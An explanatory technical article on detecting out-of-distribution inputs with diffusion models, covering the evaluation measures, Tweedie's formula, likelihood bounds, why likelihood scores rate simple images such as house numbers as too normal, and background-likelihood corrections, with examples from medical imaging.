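# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with diffusion models: likelihood and covariance scores

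## What the detector must decide and what a diffusion model provides

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that produced a model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Engineers use a detector to screen inputs to a system whose answers they would otherwise have to trust unchecked, for instance in medical imaging or autonomous driving. Diffusion models, better known as image generators, can serve as detectors because they learn what the training data look like without labels.

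In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial cancer-detection algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from a breast-screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The algorithm rates each mammogram on a scale up to 100. With one threshold for all three makes of machine, it flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images, 90.5% on GE images and 65.7% on Philips images. The Philips figure is imprecise because it rests on only 35 cancers, but the ratings were clearly lower on Philips images. Cancers that radiologists found at screening had a median rating of 28 on the Philips machine and about 75 on the other two. According to an executive of the vendor, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that this explains the gap, though they also mention differences in image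 processing and image quality. A separate threshold for the Philips machine raised the share of cancers flagged to 77.1%. Before the study, neither the programme nor its radiologists knew that the ratings differed by machine.

A software update to an existing scanner can be enough to change a classifier's errors. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulates a manufacturer's update that sharpens the images, which immediately shifts the balance between the classifier's missed cases and false positives.

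### The decision and the data available for it

When the first image from an unfamiliar machine arrives, the detector can either pass it to the diagnostic algorithm or raise an alarm, so that a radiologist reads the image without the algorithm's help. The detector usually computes a detection score $s(x)$ for the input $x$ and raises the alarm when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, as in the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). A higher score means that the input is more likely OOD.

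Detection is difficult because the builder of the detector has limited data. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the unsupervised version of the task, in which the builder has only unlabelled ID samples. A hospital is often in this position. It has an archive of images from its present machines, and the images need no diagnoses for this purpose. But it has no images from a machine it has not yet bought, so it cannot fit the detector to the way that machine's images will differ, or check beforehand that the detector responds to that difference at all.

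### Changes of content and changes of recording

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent ways an input can differ from the training data. Semantic shift is a change in content, as when a driving system trained to recognize cars and pedestrians encounters a bicycle. Covariate shift is a change in recording conditions while the content stays familiar, as when the same system is used at night. The Philips mammograms are a covariate shift because they show the same kinds of tissue and the same disease.

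Papers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) follows a common convention and counts such inputs as ID, because a good classifier should handle them. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, take the opposite view for medicine, because training data there are often too scarce to make a classifier robust, and detecting the shift can be more useful than hoping to generalise across it. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lets the application define the relevant distribution, but notes that most research targets semantic shift. A detector that learns from unlabelled images has no information about which differences matter for the diagnosis, so it may raise an alarm over a new disease, a new scanner or a harmless change in cropping. The wide definition, which counts any other distribution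 as OOD, therefore suits such a detector better.

Researchers also grade OOD data by their distance from the training data. Near-OOD data closely resemble the training data. The standard example is testing a model trained on CIFAR-10 with images from CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs with different object classes. Far-OOD data hardly resemble the training data at all, such as photographs of house numbers given to a model trained on faces. Publications draw the boundary differently. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD means semantic shift alone, and far-OOD adds a covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses near-OOD for classes left out of training within one dataset and far-OOD for a change of imaging modality. Gutbrod and colleagues train a classifier on one type of brain MRI scan and count CT scans of the same people as near-OOD.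 The diagnoses are unchanged, but no one could expect the classifier to remain reliable on CT scans. They count MRI scans of hearts and abdomens as far-OOD, and place scans from a withheld MRI scanner in a separate category, covariate-shifted ID.

These choices affect the results. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods, and the best one separated tumour images almost perfectly when species, cell type, scanner and institution all differed from the training data. It did much worse when only the cell type differed, so a good near-OOD result can depend more on differences in the scanner than on differences in the disease.

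### Two measures of a detector

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input has a higher detection score than a random ID input, so a detector that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD images score 4, 5 and 7. The OOD image has the higher score in ten of the twelve pairs (three pairs for the 4, three for the 5 and four for the 7), so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

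An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate OOD inputs as more normal than ID ones. An AUROC of 0.17 is as informative as one of 0.83, since reversing the sign of the detection score turns one into the other. But you need OOD samples to tell that the sign should be reversed, and these aren't available in the unsupervised setting.

The second measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, usually abbreviated as FPR95. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the OOD inputs, then measures the fraction of ID inputs that it also flags. With 20 OOD and 100 ID images, the detector must flag 19 of the OOD images. If 30 of the ID images also score above the threshold, the FPR95 is 30%.

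The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose 18 of 20 OOD images score above every ID image and the other two score below every ID image. The AUROC is 0.9, but detecting a nineteenth OOD image requires lowering the threshold below every ID score, which raises the false-alarm rate to 100%. The AUROC alone can therefore mislead when missing an OOD input has serious consequences.

Papers also differ in which rate they fix at 95%. Some fix the share of OOD inputs detected, while Gutbrod and colleagues fix the share of ID inputs classified correctly and report the share of OOD inputs accepted. If five of the 100 ID images are flagged and eight of the 20 OOD images are not, the reported error is 40%. Fixing the ID rate is closer to practice, because a hospital can find that threshold with a calibration set of held-out ID images. Finding the threshold for 95% OOD detection requires OOD images,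 so it is possible only in an evaluation.

### Why the diagnostic model's own confidence is not enough

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about which label fits an input is different from doubt about whether any label fits. Their objection applies to the simplest detector, which would raise an alarm whenever the diagnostic model itself is unsure. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then gave it pictures of dogs. A detector that measured distances between the network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.537. The training task did not require the network to learn what separates a cat from a dog.

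Confidence can even rise on unfamiliar inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize surgical instruments. When it labeled an image "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79% on ID images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from a different operation.

A model of the inputs themselves addresses the right question more directly, though Li and colleagues find fundamental limitations in generative models as well.

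### The diffusion model

Training a diffusion model begins by damaging the data. To each clean input $x$ the procedure adds Gaussian noise,

$$x_\sigma = x + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where the noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A small $\sigma$ leaves a light grain on the picture, and a large one buries it. A neural network, the denoiser $D$, receives the noisy input together with the noise level and estimates the clean input. Training minimises the average squared error

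$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x_\sigma, \sigma) - x \rVert^2$$

over the training data, the noise and a range of noise levels. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly while the noise level falls. A detector can use the same network without generating anything new.

Many published models, including the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), also shrink the image as they add noise, so the noisy input is $\alpha x + \beta z$. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives the form above with $\sigma = \beta/\alpha$, as *GEPC* (2026) sets out. Some networks predict the noise instead of the clean image. For these, subtracting $\sigma$ times the predicted noise from $x_\sigma$ gives the denoiser's output.

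The squared error determines what an ideal denoiser returns. Many clean images could have led to a given noisy one, and the training distribution makes some of them more plausible than others. Let $m = \mathbb{E}[x \mid x_\sigma]$ be their average, weighted by plausibility, which statisticians call the posterior mean. For any guess $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert c - x\rVert^2 \mid x_\sigma\big] = \lVert c - m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m - x\rVert^2 \mid x_\sigma\big].$$

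Only the first term on the right depends on $c$, and it is zero at $c = m$, so the ideal denoiser is the posterior mean. *Random Walks with Tweedie* (Park, McCann and colleagues, 2024) gives the full argument and shows that it holds for any positive weighting of the noise levels. This mean need not resemble a real input. If the clean value is equally likely to have been −1 or +1, the ideal denoiser returns 0, a value that never occurs in the data. Estimates from heavily noised images look blurred for the same reason.

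### The score function and Tweedie's formula

The denoiser also contains information about density. Write $p(x_\sigma)$ for the density of the noisy data, which is the training distribution blurred by Gaussian noise. The score function is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla \log p(x_\sigma)$, a vector that points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. Differentiating the blurred density gives

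$$\nabla p(x_\sigma) = \int \frac{x - x_\sigma}{\sigma^2}\; \mathcal{N}(x_\sigma; x, \sigma^2 I)\, p(x)\, dx.$$

Now divide both sides by $p(x_\sigma)$. The left side becomes the score function. The right side becomes the average of $(x - x_\sigma)/\sigma^2$ over the plausible clean inputs, which is $(m - x_\sigma)/\sigma^2$. Since $m$ is what the ideal denoiser returns, rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

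$$D(x_\sigma) = x_\sigma + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x_\sigma).$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the denoised estimate as a single uphill step on the log-density, with step size $\sigma^2$. This is useful in practice because we can't write down the density of mammograms, but we can train a network to remove noise we've added to them. The network's output minus its input, divided by $\sigma^2$, estimates the score function.

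A one-dimensional case makes the formula concrete. Let the ID data be single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and let $\sigma = 1$. The noisy values have variance 5, so their log-density is $-x_\sigma^2/10$ plus a constant, and the score function is $-x_\sigma/5$. Tweedie's formula gives

$$D(x_\sigma) = x_\sigma - \frac{x_\sigma}{5} = 0.8\,x_\sigma,$$

and a noisy value of 5 becomes an estimate of 4. At $\sigma = 4$ the noisy variance is 20, the score function is $-x_\sigma/20$, and the estimate is $x_\sigma - 16x_\sigma/20 = 0.2\,x_\sigma$. The same value of 5 now becomes 1. The noisier the observation, the closer the estimate lies to the mean of the training data.

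Suppose an OOD input is 20, ten standard deviations from the mean. At $\sigma = 1$ the estimate is 16 on average, 4 away from the input. For an ID input of 2, the estimate is 1.6 on average, only 0.4 away. In this example, the distance between input and estimate is enough to identify the outlier. With images, the same comparison sometimes fails and sometimes reverses, for reasons that a single Gaussian is too simple to show.

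The formula is exact only for the ideal denoiser. A trained network approximates it, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* notes that the approximation tends to be poor in low-density regions, where training samples are few. OOD inputs tend to fall in those regions. Adding more noise helps to some extent, because the noisy training data then spread over more of the space and the network is trained there too. But at high noise levels the blurred density loses its local structure, and the score function mostly points towards the bulk of the data. The noise levels for any detector built on a diffusion model therefore have to balance approximation error against lost local structure.

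### Reading a frozen model

Another line of research uses diffusion models to generate artificial outliers for OOD detection. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) takes a labelled dataset, samples points from sparsely populated parts of a feature space, and uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to turn them into pictures. It then trains a classifier to separate these pictures from the real ones. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pushes features of ID images across the boundary between two classes before turning them into pictures, and *GOOD* (2025) steers the generation with an existing classifier. In all this work, a classifier makes the OOD decision, and the diffusion model is used only before testing. The approach usually needs class labels, and it trains the classifier on whichever outliers the generator produces. *GOOD* acknowledges that the distribution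 the generator has learned may limit their variety.

The detectors covered here apply a diffusion model with frozen weights to the test input itself, which makes four quantities available. A suitably weighted sum of the denoising errors over the noise levels gives the density that the model assigns to the input, or a bound on it. The distance between the input and the denoiser's estimate gives a reconstruction error. As the noise level changes, the estimate or the score function traces a path whose shape may differ for unfamiliar inputs. The derivative of the denoiser, multiplied by $\sigma^2$, gives the posterior covariance, a local measure of how much the plausible clean inputs differ and in which directions. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compares detectors built on each of the four and adds one that measures how strongly the network's inner layers respond to small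 changes in the input.

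## Computing a likelihood score and why it misranks images

A diffusion model trained on a hospital's archive should assign high density to images like those in the archive and low density to others. The most obvious detection score is therefore the negative log-density, $-\log p(x)$, and the likelihood score is either this quantity or a bound on it. The weighted sum of denoising errors gives a bound. Following a differential equation from the image to pure noise gives a value that is exact for the trained network, apart from numerical error.

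### The variational bound

A diffusion model generates an image in small steps, each from a noise level $\sigma_i$ to a slightly lower one, $\sigma_{i-1}$. If the clean image $x$ were available, the correct distribution for the next image would be a Gaussian whose mean is a weighted average of $x$ and the current noisy image. The model has no access to $x$, so it uses the denoiser's estimate instead. This gives a Gaussian with the same variance and a slightly different mean. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, comes to

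$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_{i-1}^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)\lVert x-D(x_{\sigma_i},\sigma_i)\rVert^2 .$$

Averaging over the noise and summing over all steps gives an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$, apart from two terms for the ends of the process. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) give both terms in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The first measures how well the noisiest version of the image matches pure noise, and the second measures how well the least noisy version determines the clean image. Järve et al. drop the second term in training because the least noisy version is almost identical to the clean image.

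With closely spaced noise levels, the sum becomes an integral in which the squared denoising error has weight $1/\sigma^3$. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, this integral recovers the negative log-density of the training data. The data there were Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the ideal denoiser's weighted errors for an input $x$ add up to $x^2/8$ plus a constant. The ID input 2 therefore scores 0.5 and the OOD input 20 scores 50, plus the same constant.

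Many implementations change the weights. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) uses absolute instead of squared errors in the predicted noise, with a weight that rises from 0.5 at the lowest noise level to 1.5 at the highest. The resulting score still ranks images, but it no longer bounds the log-density.

The amount of computation depends on how many noise levels are included. For a typical model, the full sum takes 1,000 network evaluations per image, which is the figure Heng, Thiery and Soh give for their likelihood baseline in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024). *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) instead uses a random sample of 20 terms, which was enough for OOD detection, although more terms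 improved the results.

### The probability-flow ODE

Adding random noise is not the only way to turn the training distribution into its blurred version. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) describes an ordinary differential equation, the probability-flow ODE, that does the same without randomness. It moves each point along a smooth path $x(\sigma)$, and at every noise level the moved points have the same distribution as the noisy data. With noise added as in the previous section, the equation is

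$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = -\sigma\,\nabla\log p(x_\sigma) = \frac{x - D(x,\sigma)}{\sigma},$$

where the last step uses Tweedie's formula. To score an image, one starts at the image and follows the path up to a noise level $\sigma_{\max}$ so high that the noisy data are almost exactly Gaussian. The density at that end is easy to calculate.

It still needs a correction, because the flow pushes neighbouring points apart and thins out the density along the way. The change-of-variables formula adds this expansion back:

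$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\sigma_{\max}}\big(x(\sigma_{\max})\big) + \int_0^{\sigma_{\max}} \frac{n - \operatorname{tr} J(\sigma)}{\sigma}\, d\sigma .$$

Here $n$ is the number of values in the image, $J(\sigma)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser at $x(\sigma)$, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the one-dimensional example, the input moves from 2 to 4.47 by noise level 4 but is still one standard deviation from the mean. The log-density there is 0.80 lower than at the start, and the integral adds back the same amount.

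Computing the trace takes the most work. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so computing the diagonal entry by entry would take 3,072 derivative calculations at each step along the path. Hutchinson's estimate needs only one per step, but it adds some randomness to the result. The estimate is $v^\top J v$, where $v$ is a vector whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The products of different entries of $v$ average to zero and the square of each entry is 1, so the expected value of the estimate is the trace.

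The total computation depends on the solver, which adjusts its own step size. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) reports scoring 1,500 inputs per second on one graphics card with error tolerances of $10^{-5}$. The inputs were feature vectors of at most 2,560 numbers and the network was small, so an image model would be much slower.

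The two routes agree for an ideal denoiser but can disagree for a trained one. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proves that learning the score function well is not enough to maximise the likelihood under the ODE. Errors in the score function's derivatives also matter, as one would expect from the trace in the formula. A threshold set with one kind of likelihood score therefore should not be reused with the other.

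Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log p(x)$ divided by $n\ln 2$, with pixel values on their original scale from 0 to 255. Lower values mean higher likelihood. A model that spread its density evenly over all possible pixel values would score 8. The best model in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* reached 2.99 on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. For an image with 3,072 values, one bit per dimension equals about 2,129 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

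### House numbers rated above the training data

The problem with likelihood is older than its use with diffusion models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that maps images to Gaussian noise through invertible layers, on the everyday objects of CIFAR-10. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model gave the house numbers a log-likelihood nearly 2,300 nats higher on average. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so a few outliers did not cause the gap. The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and stopping the training early did not prevent it. However, a model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood than SVHN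 images.

Diffusion models behave the same way. Heng and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and used the variational bound as the likelihood score, which gave an AUROC of 0.091 against SVHN. In about nine of ten pairs, the house number looked more normal than the CIFAR-10 image. Their other results for the same score, with a separate model for each training set, are:

| Trained on | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Textures |
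|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.609 |
| SVHN | 0.990 | – | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.814 | 0.105 | – | 0.786 | 0.809 |

The likelihood score has a mediocre average of 0.689 over the table, but its performance varies widely between dataset pairs. It is nearly perfect when the training data are house numbers, ranks images in the wrong order when the OOD data are house numbers, and is close to chance for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

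Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) report an AUROC of 0.064 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. The small difference from 0.091 is unsurprising because they used a continuous-time model and the change-of-variables formula. They also report 0.360 for CIFAR-10 against faces, compared with Heng and colleagues' 0.574, but they used a cropped version of the face dataset.

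Goodier and Campbell report 0.941 for their full loss on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which seems to contradict the other results. The most likely explanation is a reversed sign. Their own plots show a higher loss on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN at every noise level, so a detector that treats high loss as a sign of OOD data should score below 0.5. Reversing the sign turns 0.941 into 0.059, close to the 0.064 that Kamkari and colleagues report. The two papers also roughly agree after a reversal for a model trained on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Goodier and Campbell's 0.784 becomes 0.216, and Kamkari and colleagues report 0.240. If this explanation is right, the 0.941 is another measurement of the inversion and shouldn't be cited as evidence that the likelihood score works.

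### Why a perfect model can fail

The inversion can occur even when the model's density is exactly right. Suppose the ID data is standard Gaussian noise with 3,072 independent values, as many as in a small colour image. The log-density of a sample is $-\lVert x\rVert^2/2$ plus a constant, so it is highest where all values are zero. But each squared value averages 1, so a typical sample has a squared length close to 3,072 and a log-density about 1,536 nats below the peak. Practically all samples lie in a thin shell about 55 from the centre.

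OOD samples from a Gaussian with half the variance have an average squared length of 1,536, which puts them an average of 768 nats below the peak. Their log-density is therefore 768 nats higher on average than that of real samples. The log-density of real samples has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so the two groups hardly ever overlap and the AUROC of the likelihood score is practically zero. The model still almost never generates such samples, because probability is density times volume and the region near the centre has very little volume.

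Nalisnick and colleagues found something similar in their image models. For a restricted type of Glow model that is easier to analyse, they showed that the means and variances of the pixel values, together with the curvature of the model's log-density, could explain the difference in likelihood.

This is the idea behind the typicality explanation. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues observe that a model's samples need not fall where its density is highest. On this view, images of house numbers resemble the half-variance samples in that they have high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution but lie in a region so small that samples almost never come from it. A typicality test therefore also flags inputs whose log-density is unusually high.

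Log-density is still a single number, however, so very different images can receive the same score. In the Gaussian example, an image whose 3,072 values are all exactly 1 has a squared length of 3,072, so both the likelihood score and a typicality test would treat it as an ordinary sample, though it looks nothing like noise. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, any detection score, even one computed from the true density, does no better than chance against some OOD distributions. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) finds a related weakness in likelihoods from ODE-based models. The ODE maps OOD images to noise vectors that are clearly abnormal, but in ways the likelihood does not reflect.

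Zhang and colleagues also doubt that typicality explains the image results. It requires the true CIFAR-10 distribution to include house numbers, so that someone who kept collecting CIFAR-10 images forever would eventually get one, which they find implausible. They add that if the two distributions do overlap, a wrong model can detect OOD data better than the true one. They showed this by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution and fitting a second model to 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but separated faces from the samples better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. This result is odd, but because it does occur in their experiment, it is a weak reason to reject the typicality explanation, and their doubt about house numbers in CIFAR-10 is a stronger one.

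### Smooth images are easy to denoise

The results in the table show that likelihood favours visually simple images. Pictures of house numbers have large smooth areas, while CIFAR-10 is full of fur, foliage and gravel. Goodier and Campbell explain how this affects the variational bound. At low noise levels, the denoiser has to distinguish faint noise from fine detail in the image. On a plain wall, every speckle is noise, so the denoiser can remove it even if that wall wasn't in its training data. In fur, real detail hides the noise, so the error is larger.

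Their measurements support this only in part. With a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the simpler MNIST digits had lower errors than Fashion-MNIST images at low noise levels but higher errors at high ones. The errors therefore did distinguish the digits as unfamiliar once the noise had hidden the fine detail. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images had lower errors than CIFAR-10 images at every noise level, so fine detail at low noise levels can't be the only reason for the inversion with SVHN.

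Simplicity can raise the likelihood even when the model is perfect. The average of $-\log p(x)$ over an OOD distribution $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p),$$

where the entropy $H(q)$ measures how spread out $q$ is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence how much $q$ differs from $p$. For ID data the same average is just $H(p)$. A detector should respond to the divergence, but the likelihood score adds the entropy to it. If $q$ is much less spread out than $p$, the drop in entropy can outweigh the divergence and OOD inputs will look more normal. In the Gaussian example, the entropy falls by 1,065 nats and the divergence adds back only 297, which leaves the 768 nats found above. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) offers an explanation of this kind, in which simpler datasets get high likelihood because of their low entropy.

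This explains the asymmetry. When the training data are house numbers, a CIFAR-10 image is both different and more complex, so divergence and entropy both raise its score. In practice, the likelihood score should flag images that are noisier or more detailed than those in the archive, but it could miss images from a scanner that smooths more heavily, because they could score lower than the archive's own images.

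The identity doesn't explain why the divergence of SVHN from a model trained on CIFAR-10 is so small. If the true CIFAR-10 distribution contains no house numbers, the divergence of SVHN from it is infinite, and a perfect model would detect every SVHN image. The remaining explanations address this gap between the trained model and a perfect one.

### High density in a very small region

Kamkari and colleagues use local intrinsic dimension to explain how the models can give simple OOD images higher density than the training images yet never generate them. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from an image while staying in the region of high density. A plain image has fewer such directions than a detailed one.

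They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The ID component is a flat disc, wide in two directions with standard deviation $s$ and thin in the third with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The OOD component is a needle, wide in one direction and thin in the other two. The needle's density at its centre is $s/\varepsilon$ times the disc's density at its centre. Suppose $s = 1$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, and one sample in a million comes from the needle. The mixture's density is then still ten times higher at the needle's centre than at the disc's. A thousand samples would probably include none from the needle, but a likelihood score would rate the needle's centre as the most normal input.

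To test this on images, they estimated the intrinsic dimension from the diffusion model. Close to a surface on which data concentrate, the score function points back towards the surface. Subtracting the number of independent directions among many such vectors from the dimension of the image space therefore gives the dimension of the surface. They then flagged an image if either its likelihood or its intrinsic dimension was low. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the OOD data, this raised the AUROC from 0.064 to 0.944. This is good evidence that house numbers lie in regions of low dimension. It is weaker evidence that the detector is usable, because the evaluation uses the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires OOD images. With faces as the OOD data, the AUROC rose only from 0.360 to 0.648.

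Zhang and colleagues agree that the regions are small but attribute the density there to model error. In their example, there are a million possible ID images, all equally likely, and 10,000 OOD images with a true probability of zero. A model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the OOD images, spread evenly. Each OOD image then has probability $10^{-6}$ and each ID image $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so every OOD image outranks every ID image. The average negative log-likelihood on ID test data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256. With 100 OOD images, misassigning 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the average rises only to 13.8156. Neither the test likelihood nor the generated images would reveal the error.

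A more ordinary problem is that a model may be unable to represent the data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) fits a single Gaussian to such data, and the fitted density peaks at 0, a value highly untypical of the data. Data that cluster around −1 and +1 give the same result.

Kamkari and colleagues reject model error as the cause, because in their experiments OOD images got likelihoods as high as or higher than images the model itself had generated, for which its density is correct by definition. This comparison does not rule out model error, because in the counting example, too, samples from the faulty model nearly always have lower probability than the OOD images. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the true density at an image of a house number is close to zero, so their model is wrong to assign it a high density. The two accounts are closer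 than they appear, because in both the model puts a negligible amount of probability into a region so small that the density becomes high.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the true density of CIFAR-10 at an image of a house number can't be tested. They have some indirect evidence for it, because an autoregressive image model they trained with an extra penalty on the density of OOD images kept a high likelihood on ID data. Models without the inversion therefore exist, but ordinary training does not produce them. Changing the type of generative model doesn't help either. Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.063 with a Glow-type model and 0.064 with a diffusion model. A builder therefore can't expect a better score in bits per dimension to remove the problem.

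### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model's densities can misrank inputs, because density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how the data is represented. Suppose the brightness $x$ of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 with density $2 - 2x$. A dark pixel with $x = 0.01$ has density 1.98, and a lighter one with $x = 0.25$ has density 1.5, so the dark pixel looks more normal. If we store the square root of the brightness instead, which is roughly what ordinary image files do, the densities become 0.396 and 1.5, and the lighter pixel looks more normal. Both representations contain the same information, since squaring the stored value recovers the brightness.

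Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can alter a density ranking almost arbitrarily. For a distribution with positive density everywhere, some invertible change of coordinates makes all densities equal, so the likelihood score can't distinguish any inputs. Another change can produce almost any chosen ranking. A change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution the same. They conclude that a density ranking means little unless one can justify the coordinates.

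Zhang and colleagues reply that an input outside the true distribution has density zero in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere. This particularly matters for diffusion models, whose score function always describes data with noise added. But if the noise is very small, the density at a distant image is still extremely low, so Zhang and colleagues' argument still partly holds in practice.

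The choice of coordinates matters in experiments. Ding and colleagues trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on features that a classifier had extracted from the same images. The pixel model gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, but the feature model did not. The proofs cover invertible changes of coordinates, which preserve all information, so this experiment doesn't quite match them because a classifier's features discard some.

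### When ranking by likelihood is optimal

Järve and colleagues defend the likelihood score with a proof. The best possible detector for a known OOD distribution ranks inputs by the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} .$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other ranking detects more OOD inputs than ranking by $r(x)$ at any given false-alarm rate. If the OOD data are uniform, the numerator of $r(x)$ is constant, so $r(x)$ is large exactly where $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ is small. Ranking by $-\log p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ then gives the same order and therefore the highest possible AUROC. Järve and colleagues regard uniformity as a possible assumption for someone who knows nothing about future inputs.

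Using the likelihood score in pixel coordinates amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are uniform in those coordinates, which is a poor assumption for images. An image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values is coloured static, which no scanner or camera produces. Real OOD images are concentrated in tiny parts of the space, and many of them are smooth. The OOD density in the numerator therefore varies enormously, and leaving it out can change the ranking completely. The assumption also depends on the choice of coordinates, because data that are uniform in brightness are not uniform in the square root of brightness. Järve and colleagues suggest that a suitable transformation might always make the OOD data uniform, but they leave this as a hypothesis, and finding the transformation would seem to require knowing the OOD distribution.

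In the Gaussian example, when the OOD samples have half the variance, $\log r(x)$ is a constant minus $\lVert x\rVert^2/2$. The optimal detector is then the likelihood score with its sign reversed, so the likelihood score itself is the worst possible. When the OOD samples have twice the variance, $\log r(x)$ is a constant plus $\lVert x\rVert^2/4$, and the likelihood score is optimal even though the samples are not uniform. We can't tell from ID data alone which case will arise.

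## Corrected likelihoods and likelihoods of learned features

The likelihood score omits the numerator of the optimal ratio, $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. Some corrections add a proxy for it. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets two of the best-known corrections as likelihood-ratio tests against a proxy for the OOD distribution. Other corrections keep the density but change the rule for using it. More recent work computes the likelihood of features from a pre-trained network rather than of pixels.

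### Subtracting a background likelihood

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second model on corrupted copies of the training data. The corruption replaces each pixel with a random other value, usually with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. This destroys the objects in the picture, so the second model learns mainly general statistics, such as how much of an image is empty background. The detection score is

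$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{bg}}(x) - \log p(x),$$

where $p_{\text{bg}}$ is the background model. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. With models that predict each pixel from the preceding ones, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The gain was smaller on the problem that prompted the method, which was to recognise DNA from classes of bacteria discovered after the training data were collected. There the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755.

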